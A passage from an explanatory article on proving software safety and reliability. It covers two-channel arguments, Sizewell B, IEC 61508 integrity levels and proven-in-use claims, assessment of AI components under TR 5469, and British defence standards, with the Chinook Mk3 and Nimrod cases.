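- Nobody may have found a fault in B during its final testing and verification. If somebody does, the claim of perfection is gone, and Littlewood and Rushby say the developer must replace the whole channel.
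- The assessor's doubts about A must be separate from the doubts about B.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the plant needs, the developers of B may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a term C, the probability of a cause that makes both channels fail, which makes the bound roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10^-5 for C, the lowest figure that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common causes. The total in the example then doubles to 2 × 10^-5. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 10^-4 would cut their product to 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5.

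The figure for p_B is also a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10^-2 and 10^-4 credible, but admit that assessors have no experience of estimating such a figure. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) gives cautious ways to derive it from tests, development records and proofs. Some of these methods give very pessimistic answers.

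A second channel can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. An unnecessary shutdown at a power station mostly costs money, but losing a working system in an aircraft may be dangerous.

### Sizewell B

The two-channel argument grew out of Littlewood's involvement in assessing the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code, much of which handles functions other than ordering a shutdown. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler.

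Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe how the claim for the software changed. The original requirement was a pfd of 10^-4, the lowest that British nuclear guidelines of the time allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software. Experts reviewed the development process, the tests and the code analysis, but could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. The plant's engineers then reviewed its wider safety case and found that 10^-3 was enough, partly because they could claim more for the hard-wired system. Regulators accepted 10^-3 on qualitative evidence and licensed the reactor before engineers ran the statistical test that supported it.

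Suppose the protection system as a whole needed a pfd of 10^-7, the figure mentioned earlier. If the software had a pfd of 10^-3 and engineers could simply multiply the two systems' pfds, the hard-wired system would need a pfd of 10^-4. (The real argument was more detailed, because the two systems cover different emergencies and some emergencies are more common than others.) Littlewood and Rushby's bound would justify the multiplication if 10^-4 were the probability that the hard-wired system has a design fault. But their allowance of 10^-5 for common causes is a hundred times larger than the assumed target, so their method could not support a pfd of 10^-7 for the whole system.

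### What partial confidence is worth

Nobody at Sizewell stated how confident they were in the 10^-3 figure, or how confident they needed to be. Bishop and colleagues recall that people seemed at one stage to argue that since they were reasonably sure the pfd was better than 10^-4, they could claim 10^-3 and treat it as the true figure. Bishop and colleagues investigated when such reasoning is valid.

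Suppose an assessor believes that the pfd is below y, with doubt x, and will say nothing more. The worst case consistent with this belief is that the pfd equals y if the assessor is right, and that the system fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The probability of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

An assessor who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.0005 can therefore safely claim only 0.0105, which is about twenty times worse. Nearly all of the 0.0105 comes from the 1% doubt. To turn a belief in 10^-4 into a safe claim of 10^-3, as people at Sizewell wanted, the assessor would have to be 99.91% sure. Bishop and colleagues concede that a bound this conservative is of little practical use by itself.

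After only 50 failure-free demands, the same assessor's worst case drops from 0.0105 to 0.000573. The tests rule out a system that fails on every demand. The worst remaining possibility is a system that fails on about one demand in 50, which would have had only a 37% chance of passing all 50 tests. As before, the tests must be realistic.

However long the tests go on, though, the claim can't get below 0.0005, because the assessor has expressed no belief about smaller values. The claim can go lower if the assessor gives some probability, however small, to the program having no faults. With enough failure-free demands, the assessor then becomes almost certain the program is fault-free. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to judge whether a simple program might be completely right than whether a complex one has an extremely small pfd.

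### A fallback, and repairs

A developer who has done all the feasible testing may want to argue that the duty ends there. Ladkin sketched such a defence on the safety engineers' mailing list in 2016. The developer tells the court that the software's estimated failure rate is 10^-5 per hour, that testing it to 10^-6 is infeasible, and that the ALARP requirement is therefore met. (Ladkin put the necessary testing at 45 million hours, but the zero-failure bound gives 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence.) According to Ladkin, someone has argued this in court.

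The defence is incomplete as an ALARP argument because more testing is only one way to reduce the risk. The hoist company can't test its controller for 10,000 years, but that doesn't justify refusing to fit a £5,000 brake.

Bishop (2016), in *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, replied to Ladkin that the software's initial failure rate doesn't matter much in the long run if a fallback elsewhere in the system can usually prevent disaster, the program has few dangerous faults, and developers usually fix a fault once it appears.

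The mathematics is in Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*. Let p_fix be the chance that, after a failure, developers find the fault and remove it from every copy in use. On average the fault causes 1/p_fix failures before it is gone. If there are N dangerous faults, and a failure leads to an accident with probability p_acc, then over the life of the whole fleet

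expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

The failure rate does not appear in the formula, because a fault that causes failures more often also gets fixed sooner. This assumes that the fleet stops operating during each repair.

Bishop gives a hypothetical aviation example with one dangerous fault, a 10% chance of fixing it after each failure and a one-in-1,000 chance that a failure causes an accident. On average, the fleet would have ten failures and 0.01 accidents. If the fleet kept flying during repairs that took three months each, these figures would roughly double. The table shows the average accident rate over five years in that case.

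| Software failures per hour | Accidents per hour, never fixing the fault | Accidents per hour, fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 3.5 × 10^-9 |
| 10^-4 | 10^-7 | 1.3 × 10^-9 |
| 10^-5 | 10^-8 | 0.8 × 10^-9 |

A hundredfold improvement in the software reduces accidents only about fourfold if developers fix the fault. The figure in the middle row is already close to the aviation target of 10^-9.

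These are averages, and the risk is not spread evenly. With a failure rate of 10^-4, the first passengers would face an accident rate of 10^-7 per hour, a hundred times the target. Bishop acknowledges this and says regulators don't currently accept such arguments. The model also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, which is often untrue. Bishop suggests using the model to support a claim that the software has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be about a 98% chance that the fault never caused an accident.

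The same reasoning applies to the hoist controller, whose engineers couldn't say whether it would fail once in a hundred years or once in a million. Suppose the controller has one dangerous fault, and after any failure the company stops all 500 hoists and has an even chance of fixing it. The fleet should then have no more than two dangerous failures on average, whatever the failure rate. Since one in ten is fatal, that means 0.2 deaths. Backup brakes would prevent 0.18 of these, a benefit worth £360,000, or £720 per hoist. With the factor of three, the company could refuse any brake costing £2,160 or more, including the £5,000 one. If the controller had three such faults, the threshold would be £6,480 and the company would have to fit the £5,000 brake.

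So the hoist company would need to know how many dangerous faults remain instead of the failure rate. Bishop proposes estimating that number from experience with similar systems, and the company would again have to decide which systems are similar enough.

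## What does an IEC 61508 integrity level allow a developer to claim about software?

Many developers make none of these arguments and follow a standard instead. The main international one is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which covers the electronic and software-based systems that keep machinery and plant safe. The current edition dates from 2010. It has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), each tied to a range of failure probabilities and a set of development methods. The standard never shows that the methods for a level produce the failure probability that goes with it, though a developer who has followed the SIL 3 methods may be tempted to claim the SIL 3 probability.

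### From a hazard to a level

Engineers start by listing the hazards of the machine or plant. They estimate how often each hazard would cause harm without protection, and how serious the harm would be. They then compare this with the risk they consider tolerable and divide the necessary risk reduction among protective measures. A *safety function* is one such measure, an action that makes or keeps the plant safe when a particular danger arises, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Its SIL depends on how much of the risk reduction it has to provide.

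Suppose that a chemical vessel would burst once in five years without protection, and that the company will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The protective measures must together stop all but one in 2,000 of these events. If a mechanical relief valve works nine times in ten and fails independently of the electronic shutdown system, the shutdown system may fail on no more than one demand in 200. That is a pfd of 0.005, which falls within SIL 2. Some companies use quicker methods, such as a flowchart called a risk graph or a table based on the severity of the accident. Both are in the guidance on setting levels in Part 5, which IEC (2025) circulated as a draft.

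For hardware, the SIL is a numerical target. Parts wear out at rates listed in industry databases, so engineers can calculate whether the valve, sensor and wiring meet the target. Software inherits the SIL of the safety function it helps carry out, and if developers can't separate the critical code from the rest of the program, the whole program inherits it. But for software, the developer uses tables of recommended methods for specifying, designing, coding and testing the program, and the recommendations get stronger as the level rises.

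Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that IEC 61508 never requires anyone to demonstrate that software is reliable, because a safety function can't meet its reliability target unless its software is reliable enough. They know of very few cases in which a developer has demonstrated this to an assessor's satisfaction, and they think developers should do it routinely.

A program can't have a SIL of its own, because how often it fails depends on where it is used. The shutdown program described earlier, which fails when a pressure spike coincides with a recalibration, fails on one demand in 2,000 at the first plant (in the SIL 3 range) and one in 200 at the second (in the SIL 2 range). The standard grades components separately by *systematic capability*, from SC 1 to SC 4, according to how well their development methods guard against systematic failures. A supplier who advertises a "SIL 3 operating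 system" can properly mean only that it has the systematic capability for use in a SIL 3 function.

### What the four levels would take to test

IEC 61508 uses the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for functions that act no more than once a year and the failure rate per hour for all others. The table gives the ranges for both measures, with the amount of failure-free testing that would show, at 99% confidence, that a program is within the upper limit of each range.

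| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 46 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 460 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 4,600 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 46,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 460 million |

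The highest level for rare demands is easier to test than the lowest level for continuous operation. If each simulated emergency takes a minute, 46,000 of them take about 32 days. One copy of the software would need 52 years to run the 460,000 hours for continuous SIL 1, and 100 copies would need about six months. For continuous SIL 4, 100 copies would need more than 500 years.

This is because the two ranges in each row describe roughly the same frequency of failure for a system that acts once a year. If it fails on a tenth of its demands, it fails about once in ten years, or roughly 10^-5 per hour. But its testers can skip the idle year and simulate only the emergency, while a system that is always working has no idle time to skip. The invented hoist controller falls between these cases, because its rate of about eight lifts an hour makes it count as continuous, but a simulator can run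 those lifts much faster than real time.

The developer of a shutdown system can often do enough testing to support the reliability claim that its SIL implies, even at SIL 4. For a continuous system, the amount of testing required soon becomes impractical as the SIL rises, and the developer must rely on other evidence.

### "Proven in use"

When thousands of customers already run a program, their use supplies the operating hours without further testing by the developer. IEC 61508 allows for this and calls it *proven in use*. Annex D of Part 7 explains how to draw statistical conclusions from a program's operating history, using the same reasoning as the zero-failure bound. Assessors have told Ladkin and Littlewood that a sizeable number of developers simply want to add up the hours and read off a SIL.

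In Ladkin and Littlewood's main example, a client wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which the relevant function never failed. The requirement in the table is 46 million hours, so the client appears to have more than twice what is needed.

Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim because the bound applies to repeated, independent trials. For an operating system, the only plausible trial is a whole session from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything that reaches the machine during the session, including the order and timing. Almost no session will occur twice, so the logs cover only a small fraction of the possible sessions. Ladkin and Littlewood say that exactly these sessions would have to recur in the client's new application, and they don't see how anyone could show that.

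Part of this is too strong, because random tests of an ordinary program also seldom repeat an input, and the bound still holds as long as the tests and the later use come from the same operational profile. The client's difficulty is showing that the profile is the same. The logs come from other people's machines doing other jobs, which nobody chose to resemble a SIL 3 application.

Another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples shows how a small difference in use can matter. Some programs stop doing their normal job and enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. The supplier's records wouldn't include this mode, because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal use, and the new customer may not know it exists. If that combination sometimes occurs in the new application, the program will fail there despite its failure-free record.

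Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the old and new profiles must be identical, but a developer can sometimes make a weaker claim when they differ. If the new application is the same as the old one except for one demand in 5,000, its pfd can't exceed the old figure by more than one in 5,000. A history that supported a pfd of 10^-4 would then support 3 × 10^-4, so the claim would fall from SIL 4 to SIL 3. This requires knowing how often the new situations arise, and it doesn't help if every input changes slightly, for instance because a new sensor reads half a degree high. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on assessing critical systems, explains that software has many sharp decision points, so a small change in its inputs can change its behaviour completely.

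The sessions also aren't strictly independent trials. Linux deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to provide unpredictable values for its random-number generator, so each session begins with traces of the one before. Ladkin and Littlewood repeat a story that the generator stopped working properly after somebody changed it to clear that memory. In practice, the lack of independence probably matters less than the difference in profile, unless the leftover data can trigger a failure.

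The program must also stay the same. If a supplier issues an update every month, it would need about 630 copies running without a break to collect 460,000 hours on one version, which is enough only for continuous SIL 1. It would also need a reliable way of noticing every failure. According to the book chapter, these conditions are so strict that Annex D is "all but inapplicable in most cases for software". In October 2022 a message to the safety engineers' mailing list, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, reported almost universal agreement that the annex was inadequate, but much disagreement about what to add. Its writer had set up a German committee on the question in 2016, but the committee fell apart.

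### Where the level enters an ALARP argument

IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. ALARP appears in an annex to Part 5, which is guidance and not a requirement. The annex sets out HSE's three regions and sorts risks into four classes by frequency and severity. In the second class, a company may leave a risk alone only if reducing it is impracticable or the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In the third, it may do so if the cost would exceed the improvement. The test for the third class is weaker than the one British courts took from *Edwards*, so a British company that followed the annex exactly could fall short of its legal duty.

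Other countries use other tests. An ISO/IEC technical report on AI (2024) lists ALARP alongside several of them, including the French GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

Setting a SIL addresses the first half of an ALARP argument, which is whether the risk is tolerable. In the vessel example, SIL 2 reduces the risk to one burst in 10,000 years. The company must still ask whether a SIL 3 shutdown system, a second relief valve or a stronger vessel would be worth the extra cost. If it stops when it reaches the required SIL, it has shown that the risk is tolerable but not yet that it is ALARP.

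The SIL can help with the second half in two ways. An inspector may accept the standard as relevant good practice, and following it then normally settles the matter without any figure for the software's failure rate. Or the company may use the SIL's failure rate in the cost comparison, and the result then depends heavily on whether the software actually achieves that rate.

The integrity level claimed for the hoist controller can decide whether the company must fit a backup brake. At the upper limit for SIL 3 in continuous mode, 10^-7 dangerous failures per hour, the controller fails dangerously once in about 1,140 years. At the earlier prices, the company could then refuse a backup brake only if it cost about £9,500 or more, so it must fit the £5,000 one. At the upper limit for SIL 4, the threshold falls to about £950 and the company may refuse the brake. If the company assumed the SIL 4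 rate because the developers had used SIL 4 methods, it would save £5,000 per hoist without having shown that the controller meets that rate.

### Do the methods deliver the failure rate?

Littlewood and Strigini complain that experts have never agreed on what failure rates the methods for each level achieve. A safety integrity level (SIL) sets a limit on how often a function may fail, while evidence that a team used good methods gives an assessor some confidence in the team's work. That confidence is not a failure rate, so someone has to argue that it is enough to support the one the SIL requires, and the standard doesn't provide that argument. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, call this missing step an "inductive gap".

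Habli and colleagues cite two earlier sceptics. Redmill wrote in 2000 that the methods for each level reflect value judgements and that even good methods, carefully followed, "do not necessarily lead to the achievement of the defined SIL". In 2001 McDermid questioned whether software built to higher levels fails less often than software built to lower ones, though he admitted that his assessment wasn't conclusive.

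DO-178B, the civil aviation standard of the time, also required more work for software at higher grades, but it stated that a grade does not imply a failure rate and that engineers can't use a grade in safety calculations as they would a hardware failure rate. IEC 61508 uses the same integrity level to set both the required methods and the target failure rate, which makes it easier to infer a failure rate from the methods used.

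The methods are still sound engineering practice, and critical software written by careful teams has a good service record. Habli and colleagues mention case studies by Shooman (1996) in which operating data suggested failure rates below 10^-7 per hour. They also accept that a rigorous process gives an assessor better reason to trust the test results and proofs it produces.

However, the service record is weaker evidence than it looks. Bishop's model of fallbacks and repairs, described in the last section, gives low accident rates even for mediocre software, so an assessor can't judge from a record of few accidents whether the software met its SIL. An assessor could judge this from a record of failures, but a shutdown system that acts once a year meets few demands. Collecting the 4,600 demands needed for SIL 3 would take 460 such systems ten years, and the result would apply only to that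 program, not to the methods in general.

Service records also provide the least evidence at the higher integrity levels, where a developer most needs it. A few dozen demands can check a SIL 1 claim for a rarely used system. To confirm a continuous-mode SIL 4 claim, 1,000 copies of a product would have to run constantly for more than 50 years without a failure.

Even strong confidence in the development methods supports a weaker claim than a developer might expect. By the worst-case formula of Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is 99% sure that SIL 3 methods have produced a pfd below 10^-3 can safely claim a pfd no better than 0.011, which falls in SIL 1. Fifty realistic demands without a failure would improve the claim to 0.00107, close to the SIL 3 limit but still in SIL 2.

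Habli and colleagues propose that developers close the gap with an explicit argument about the product. The developer would state what the software must do to keep the plant safe and explain why each test or proof is evidence that it does, instead of reporting that the team did the recommended testing. The evidence should be stronger where the required integrity is higher. Developers would still have to judge how strong is strong enough, so this narrows the gap without removing it. But a reviewer can see that judgement and dispute it, which is hard to do with a completed table of methods.

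### The third edition

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, still applies in December 2026, but IEC has nearly finished replacing it. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3, on software, in June, and voting closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

IEC (2026) says that Part 3 of the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that its software has achieved. *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft of Part 1 from the British standards body BSI, also states that applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL.

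Part 3 incorporates the proven-in-use rules from a separate 2016 specification and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4. In the continuous case, these levels need tens or hundreds of millions of hours of operation. A popular operating system can reach such totals, since about 5,250 copies running for a year accumulate 46 million hours. The difficulty is showing that the hours are relevant, which Ladkin and Littlewood's client could not do despite having plenty of them. The value of the extension depends largely on how strictly developers and assessors apply the conditions. Part 7 will have a revised Annex D with new explanations and examples, according to IEC (2026).

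None of the listed changes to Part 3 requires developers to demonstrate the failure rate of software. Developers will still choose their methods from graded tables, and the gap that Habli and colleagues described remains.

### Components that learn from data

The methods in those tables assume that somebody writes a specification and then writes code to meet it. A neural network that recognises people in a camera image has no such specification, because its developers supply examples and a training process sets its internal values. Two researchers at IFA, a German institute for workplace safety, complained in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that IEC 61508 contained nothing usable on such systems. (KAN is a German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standards work.)

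The third edition addresses AI mostly by referring to other documents. According to IEC (2026), the change to Part 1 clarifies its scope and refers to outside guidance. The 2025 draft sorted software into three classes. Part 1 would apply as it stands to class I, but to class II only with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Under the draft, engineers could still use SILs for the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III.

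The classes come from the 2024 technical report TR 5469. In class I, developers can build and review the AI component under existing safety standards. In class II, those standards aren't fully sufficient, but developers can find extra methods to cover what the standards don't. In class III, no known methods are sufficient. A single product can span several classes, since the ordinary code that runs a neural network usually belongs in class I, while the network itself is more likely to be in class II or III.

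The report combines these classes with six *usage levels*, which describe the AI's role. The examples in the table are invented for the hoist.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A camera network applies the brake when someone walks under the load |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network listens for brake wear and alerts a technician |
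| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the braking code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | An AI tool writes the code for a wear display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A scheduler changes how often the brake must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | An AI system orders spare parts |

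At level D, existing safety standards are enough for any class of AI, and the system may keep learning while in use. From A1 to C, all learning must stop before the system goes into service. Class II components at these levels need an appropriate set of extra requirements, and in 2024 ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set for class III.

The IFA researchers found the classes circular because they depend on whether a component can comply with safety standards, and the report was written because those standards didn't cover AI. The classes also don't depend on the features of the technology or the actual risk from the whole system. The researchers preferred the report's later discussion of specific properties, such as how far people can explain a system's decisions. Their criticism is fair. In practice, a developer can't look up the class of a neural network and must argue for it case by case.

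TR 5469 explains why that argument is hard. The training data take the place of a specification, so there are no separate statements to check one by one. In ordinary software, engineers can usually add a safeguard against one hazard and test it by itself, but extra training examples for one hazard can change how a model handles another. Testing is also less efficient because a trained model's structure doesn't match the structure of the problem the way well-written code does. Conditions in the world may also drift away from the training data after the system goes into service.

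The report describes two options. Engineers can analyse the trained model until people understand its behaviour, which in theory would make it class I, though this is generally harder. Or they can assess it indirectly by examining how its developers built it. They would check that the data cover every dangerous situation in the hazard analysis, that each situation has enough varied test cases, and that small changes to an input don't disrupt the result. The number of test cases needed depends partly on the required probability of success.

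With the indirect option, developers again infer behaviour from development methods, but with less experience to support the inference than they have for ordinary software. Thorough data preparation probably makes a network safer, but nobody can yet say what failure rate it produces. A developer who wants a figure still needs statistical testing. This suits some networks quite well. A camera network, for example, judges each image separately, and testers can collect images in bulk. The tests must still match the operational profile, which for a camera network includes the weather, the lighting and the clothes people wear.

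TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to BSI, the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508 is preparing it with the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. DIN, the German standards body, says the first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional systems that guard an AI system, and for AI tools that help develop safety functions. It will supplement existing safety standards. The series is still in draft. Comments on the third part, a set of worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

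Until TS 22440 is ready, a developer can avoid most of the difficulty by changing the design. TR 5469 suggests moving the AI out of the safety function, to usage level C, and giving that function to a conventional system. The hoist's camera network could then slow the load whenever it detects a person, as an extra precaution, while a simple barrier switch with its own SIL stops the hoist if anyone enters the area. Because the network could only reduce the risk further, the developer could show that the risk is tolerable without knowing the network's failure rate.

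## How have British defence standards framed ALARP claims for software?

Habli and colleagues want developers to argue from evidence about their product instead of reporting that they used the recommended methods. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) adopted that approach in its Defence Standards (Def Stans) in the 2000s but has since partly returned to relying on methods. These standards bind a supplier when a contract cites them. Def Stan 00-55 covers software, while Def Stan 00-56 covers the safety of the whole system and contains the ALARP requirement.

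| Date | Standard | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | 00-55, interim | Requires formal methods for safety-critical software |
| December 1996 | 00-56, Issue 2 | Sets out a safety programme for defence projects |
| August 1997 | 00-55, Issue 2 | Extends to all safety-related software |
| December 2004 | 00-56, interim Issue 3 | Contractor proposes how to show that the system is safe |
| April 2005 | 00-55 | MOD declares it obsolete |
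| June 2007 | 00-56, Issue 4 | Drops the interim label and clarifies the text |
| 2015 | 00-55, interim Issue 3 | Returns, covering "programmable elements" |
| July 2021 | 00-55, Issue 5 | Latest issue |
| October 2023 | 00-56, Issue 8 | Latest issue |

### From methods to arguments

The first version of 00-55 (Ministry of Defence, 1991) applied only to safety-critical software. It was best known for requiring formal methods, which meant developers had to write the specification in mathematical notation and show, by proof or rigorous argument, that the program satisfied it. *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (Ministry of Defence, 1997) covered all safety-related software and still required formal specification, with some room to relax the requirements at lower integrity levels.

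A fixed list of methods is easy to inspect and suits software that a supplier writes from scratch for the MOD. It works badly for finished commercial products, because the buyer can't change how someone else wrote them. Following the list also doesn't establish that the whole system is safe, since a program can satisfy a specification that is itself wrong.

Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Def Stan 00-56, 2004), bidders had to explain how they would meet the requirements, and the contractor then had to produce a safety case strong enough for the risk. Four months later the ministry declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete. According to Jolliffe's *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), people expected 00-56 to supply the missing guidance on software.

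### What Issue 4 asked of the evidence

Issue 4 of Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), treats software as one element of a system, along with people, procedures and equipment. The contractor must provide "compelling evidence" that the system meets its safety requirements, and the evidence should be objective where possible.

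The amount and quality of evidence must be in proportion to the risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. The 2004 text called for effort in proportion to risk and complexity, and Issue 4 added unfamiliarity. Risk here means the risk before any protective measures, so a contractor can't justify thin evidence by citing the safeguards it is supposed to support. Guidance to the standard, reproduced by the catalogue GlobalSpec, calls for much more detailed analysis where both the problem and the solution are unfamiliar.

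The evidence for a protective measure must also be in proportion to how much risk the measure removes. In the earlier chemical vessel example, the relief valve prevents nine bursts in ten, while the shutdown system has to prevent all but one in 200 of the rest, so it would need much stronger evidence.

Issue 4 also requires diverse evidence, so that a mistake in one piece doesn't invalidate the whole argument. If the hoist company's simulator can't reveal a certain fault in the controller, an analysis of the code might. But different kinds of evidence can share a weakness, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did. Tests and proofs might start from the same mistaken specification, for example. The standard gives no measure of diversity, and the contractor must instead agree a strategy with the MOD.

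*Counter-evidence* is evidence that would undermine the safety claim. The mandatory part of Issue 4 doesn't use the term, but it requires contractors to collect data from the system in use, investigate anything that may refute the safety case, and act to make the system safe if the data do refute it. This requirement applies only to evidence found in service.

Guidance written for the MOD by the Software Systems Engineering Initiative went further. Menon, Hawkins and colleagues summarise it in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (SoBP stands for Standard of Best Practice). Under this guidance, the contractor should show that somebody searched for counter-evidence, and should assess how any findings affect the argument. For the hoist controller, engineers might read fault reports from the supplier's earlier products, interview operators about near misses, and run the inputs most likely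 to make the controller fail.

A search that finds no fault is stronger evidence that none exists if it was likely to find one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers think a controller is equally likely to have a dangerous fault or not. If their search had an 80% chance of finding such a fault, finding nothing raises their confidence in the controller from 50% to 83%, but if it had a 10% chance, their confidence rises only to 53%. Engineers who report "no counter-evidence found" in a safety case should therefore also say how thoroughly they searched.

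### How the contractor's argument reaches the ministry

Suppose the MOD buys the hypothetical hoists for an aircraft hangar. The contractor and the MOD first agree on what counts as the system, where the MOD will use it and what level of risk is tolerable, which they can state in numbers or words. The contractor then lists the hazards in a log, including the controller releasing the brake while a load is hanging. From this hazard, the engineers derive a software requirement, perhaps that the software must apply the brake within half a second of the motor losing power.

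Menon, Hawkins and colleagues say that the software argument must then establish four things:

- The requirements are the right ones for controlling the hazards.
- The software satisfies them.
- Engineers can trace each requirement back to a hazard and forward into the code.
- The software is free of basic errors, such as dividing by zero, and the developers know which version they are delivering.

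Technical experts judge whether the evidence is good enough, but a manager makes the final decision. The argument will almost certainly have *assurance deficits*, gaps in the evidence or reasoning that leave a claim uncertain. The manager can let work proceed, let it proceed with specified extra work, or send some of it back. If nobody can find a way to deal with a serious gap, the project enters a "containment" phase to look for another remedy, and may end there. ACARP, a test devised for use with Issue 4, is meant to show when a gap is small enough to leave.

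The contractor's argument covers only the software's contribution to the risk. The MOD has to combine that argument with what it knows about the crews, the maintenance and the other equipment in the hangar before it can judge whether the whole risk is ALARP.

Under Issue 4, the contractor accepted the risk jointly with a *duty holder*, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) official responsible for the system's safety. Both had to agree that the evidence was sufficient, and an independent party would arbitrate if they couldn't. The current version, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), leaves the judgement to the MOD's "accountable persons". Contractors must still reduce the risks they control, and the standard states that they can't claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution.

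More than one official may have to decide. The official who buys the hoists relies on the contractor's safety case, while the official who operates them must assess the risk where they are used. If the navy moved a hoist from the hangar to a ship, the rolling deck would change the operational profile, and the navy might need a separate operating safety case to cover the difference.

Unless a stricter rule applies, the 2023 standard commits the MOD to reducing every known risk to life to "levels that are As Low As Reasonably Practicable (ALARP) and tolerable". If a risk is intolerable, the MOD must reduce it whatever the cost. Issue 4 was more permissive because it defined an unacceptable risk as one that people tolerate "only under exceptional circumstances".

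Issue 4 also counted the loss of military capability as a cost. If fitting a £5,000 backup brake took the hoist out of service during a deployment, the MOD could count the lost service as well as the £5,000 when deciding whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This is reasonable, since aircraft that can't fly may put other people in danger. But capability has no market price, so counting it also gives the MOD more room to refuse a safety measure.

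The comparison still needs an estimate of the risk. Issue 4 requires the contractor to estimate the likelihood and severity of each accident and to record the assumptions so that others can reconstruct the result. But however well the contractor organised the argument, the hoist engineers' guesses about their controller would still differ too much to settle whether the MOD must fit a backup brake. According to the guidance in the GlobalSpec catalogue, the "ultimate test" of whether evidence is adequate is whether the safety case is accepted, which gives the official who accepts it a lot of discretion.

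### Chinook Mk3: missing evidence

In 1995 the MOD ordered 14 Chinook helicopters from Boeing. Six entered service without trouble. Boeing modified the other eight to the Mk3 standard for special forces and delivered them in 2001 for about £259 million. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that their cockpit software did not meet British military airworthiness requirements, according to 4ni's *MoD Chinook affair is a gold standard cock up says chairman*.

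Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) reported the auditors' finding that the helicopters could fly only in clear weather and above 500 feet. The auditors expected the MOD to need another £127 million to bring them into service by 2007, nine years late and 50% over budget. The project to fix the helicopters moved slowly, and in 2007 the MOD decided to convert them to nearly the same design as its existing Chinooks. FlightGlobal put the total cost at about £422 million, including some work on the existing fleet, with deliveries from mid-2009 through 2010. The first would arrive about eleven years late.

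The MOD couldn't show that the Chinook's software was safe, and under ALARP that is enough to ground an aircraft, although nobody had shown that the software was dangerous. UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) traced the problem to the original contract, which was so poorly defined that the MOD couldn't easily get the source code it needed for certification.

Without source code, engineers can't analyse the program or prove anything about it, so they must rely mostly on tests. If the eight helicopters each flew 500 hours a year, then by the zero-failure bound they would need about 1,150 years to show, with 99% confidence, that the software had a dangerous failure less than once in a million hours.

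Menon, Hawkins and colleagues cite the Mk3 helicopter as a project that suffered from a lack of guidance on judging software under Issue 4. Better guidance might have helped the officials who later had to assess the helicopters, but it couldn't have given them the source code. The MOD needed to secure that in the contract, twelve years before Issue 4 appeared.

Grounding the helicopters also created safety risks. The National Audit Office said that the delay worsened a shortage of helicopters for military operations. Troops without a helicopter may have to travel by road, and an ALARP judgement about the helicopter alone leaves out the risk of those journeys. The National Audit Office's 2008 report, *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters*, stressed timely decisions and a clear understanding of requirements. For software, that includes deciding what evidence will be needed while the supplier can still agree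 to provide it.

### Nimrod XV230: evidence nobody looked for

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and caught fire on an exposed hot-air duct, and software was not to blame. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine the wider causes, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, appeared in 2009.

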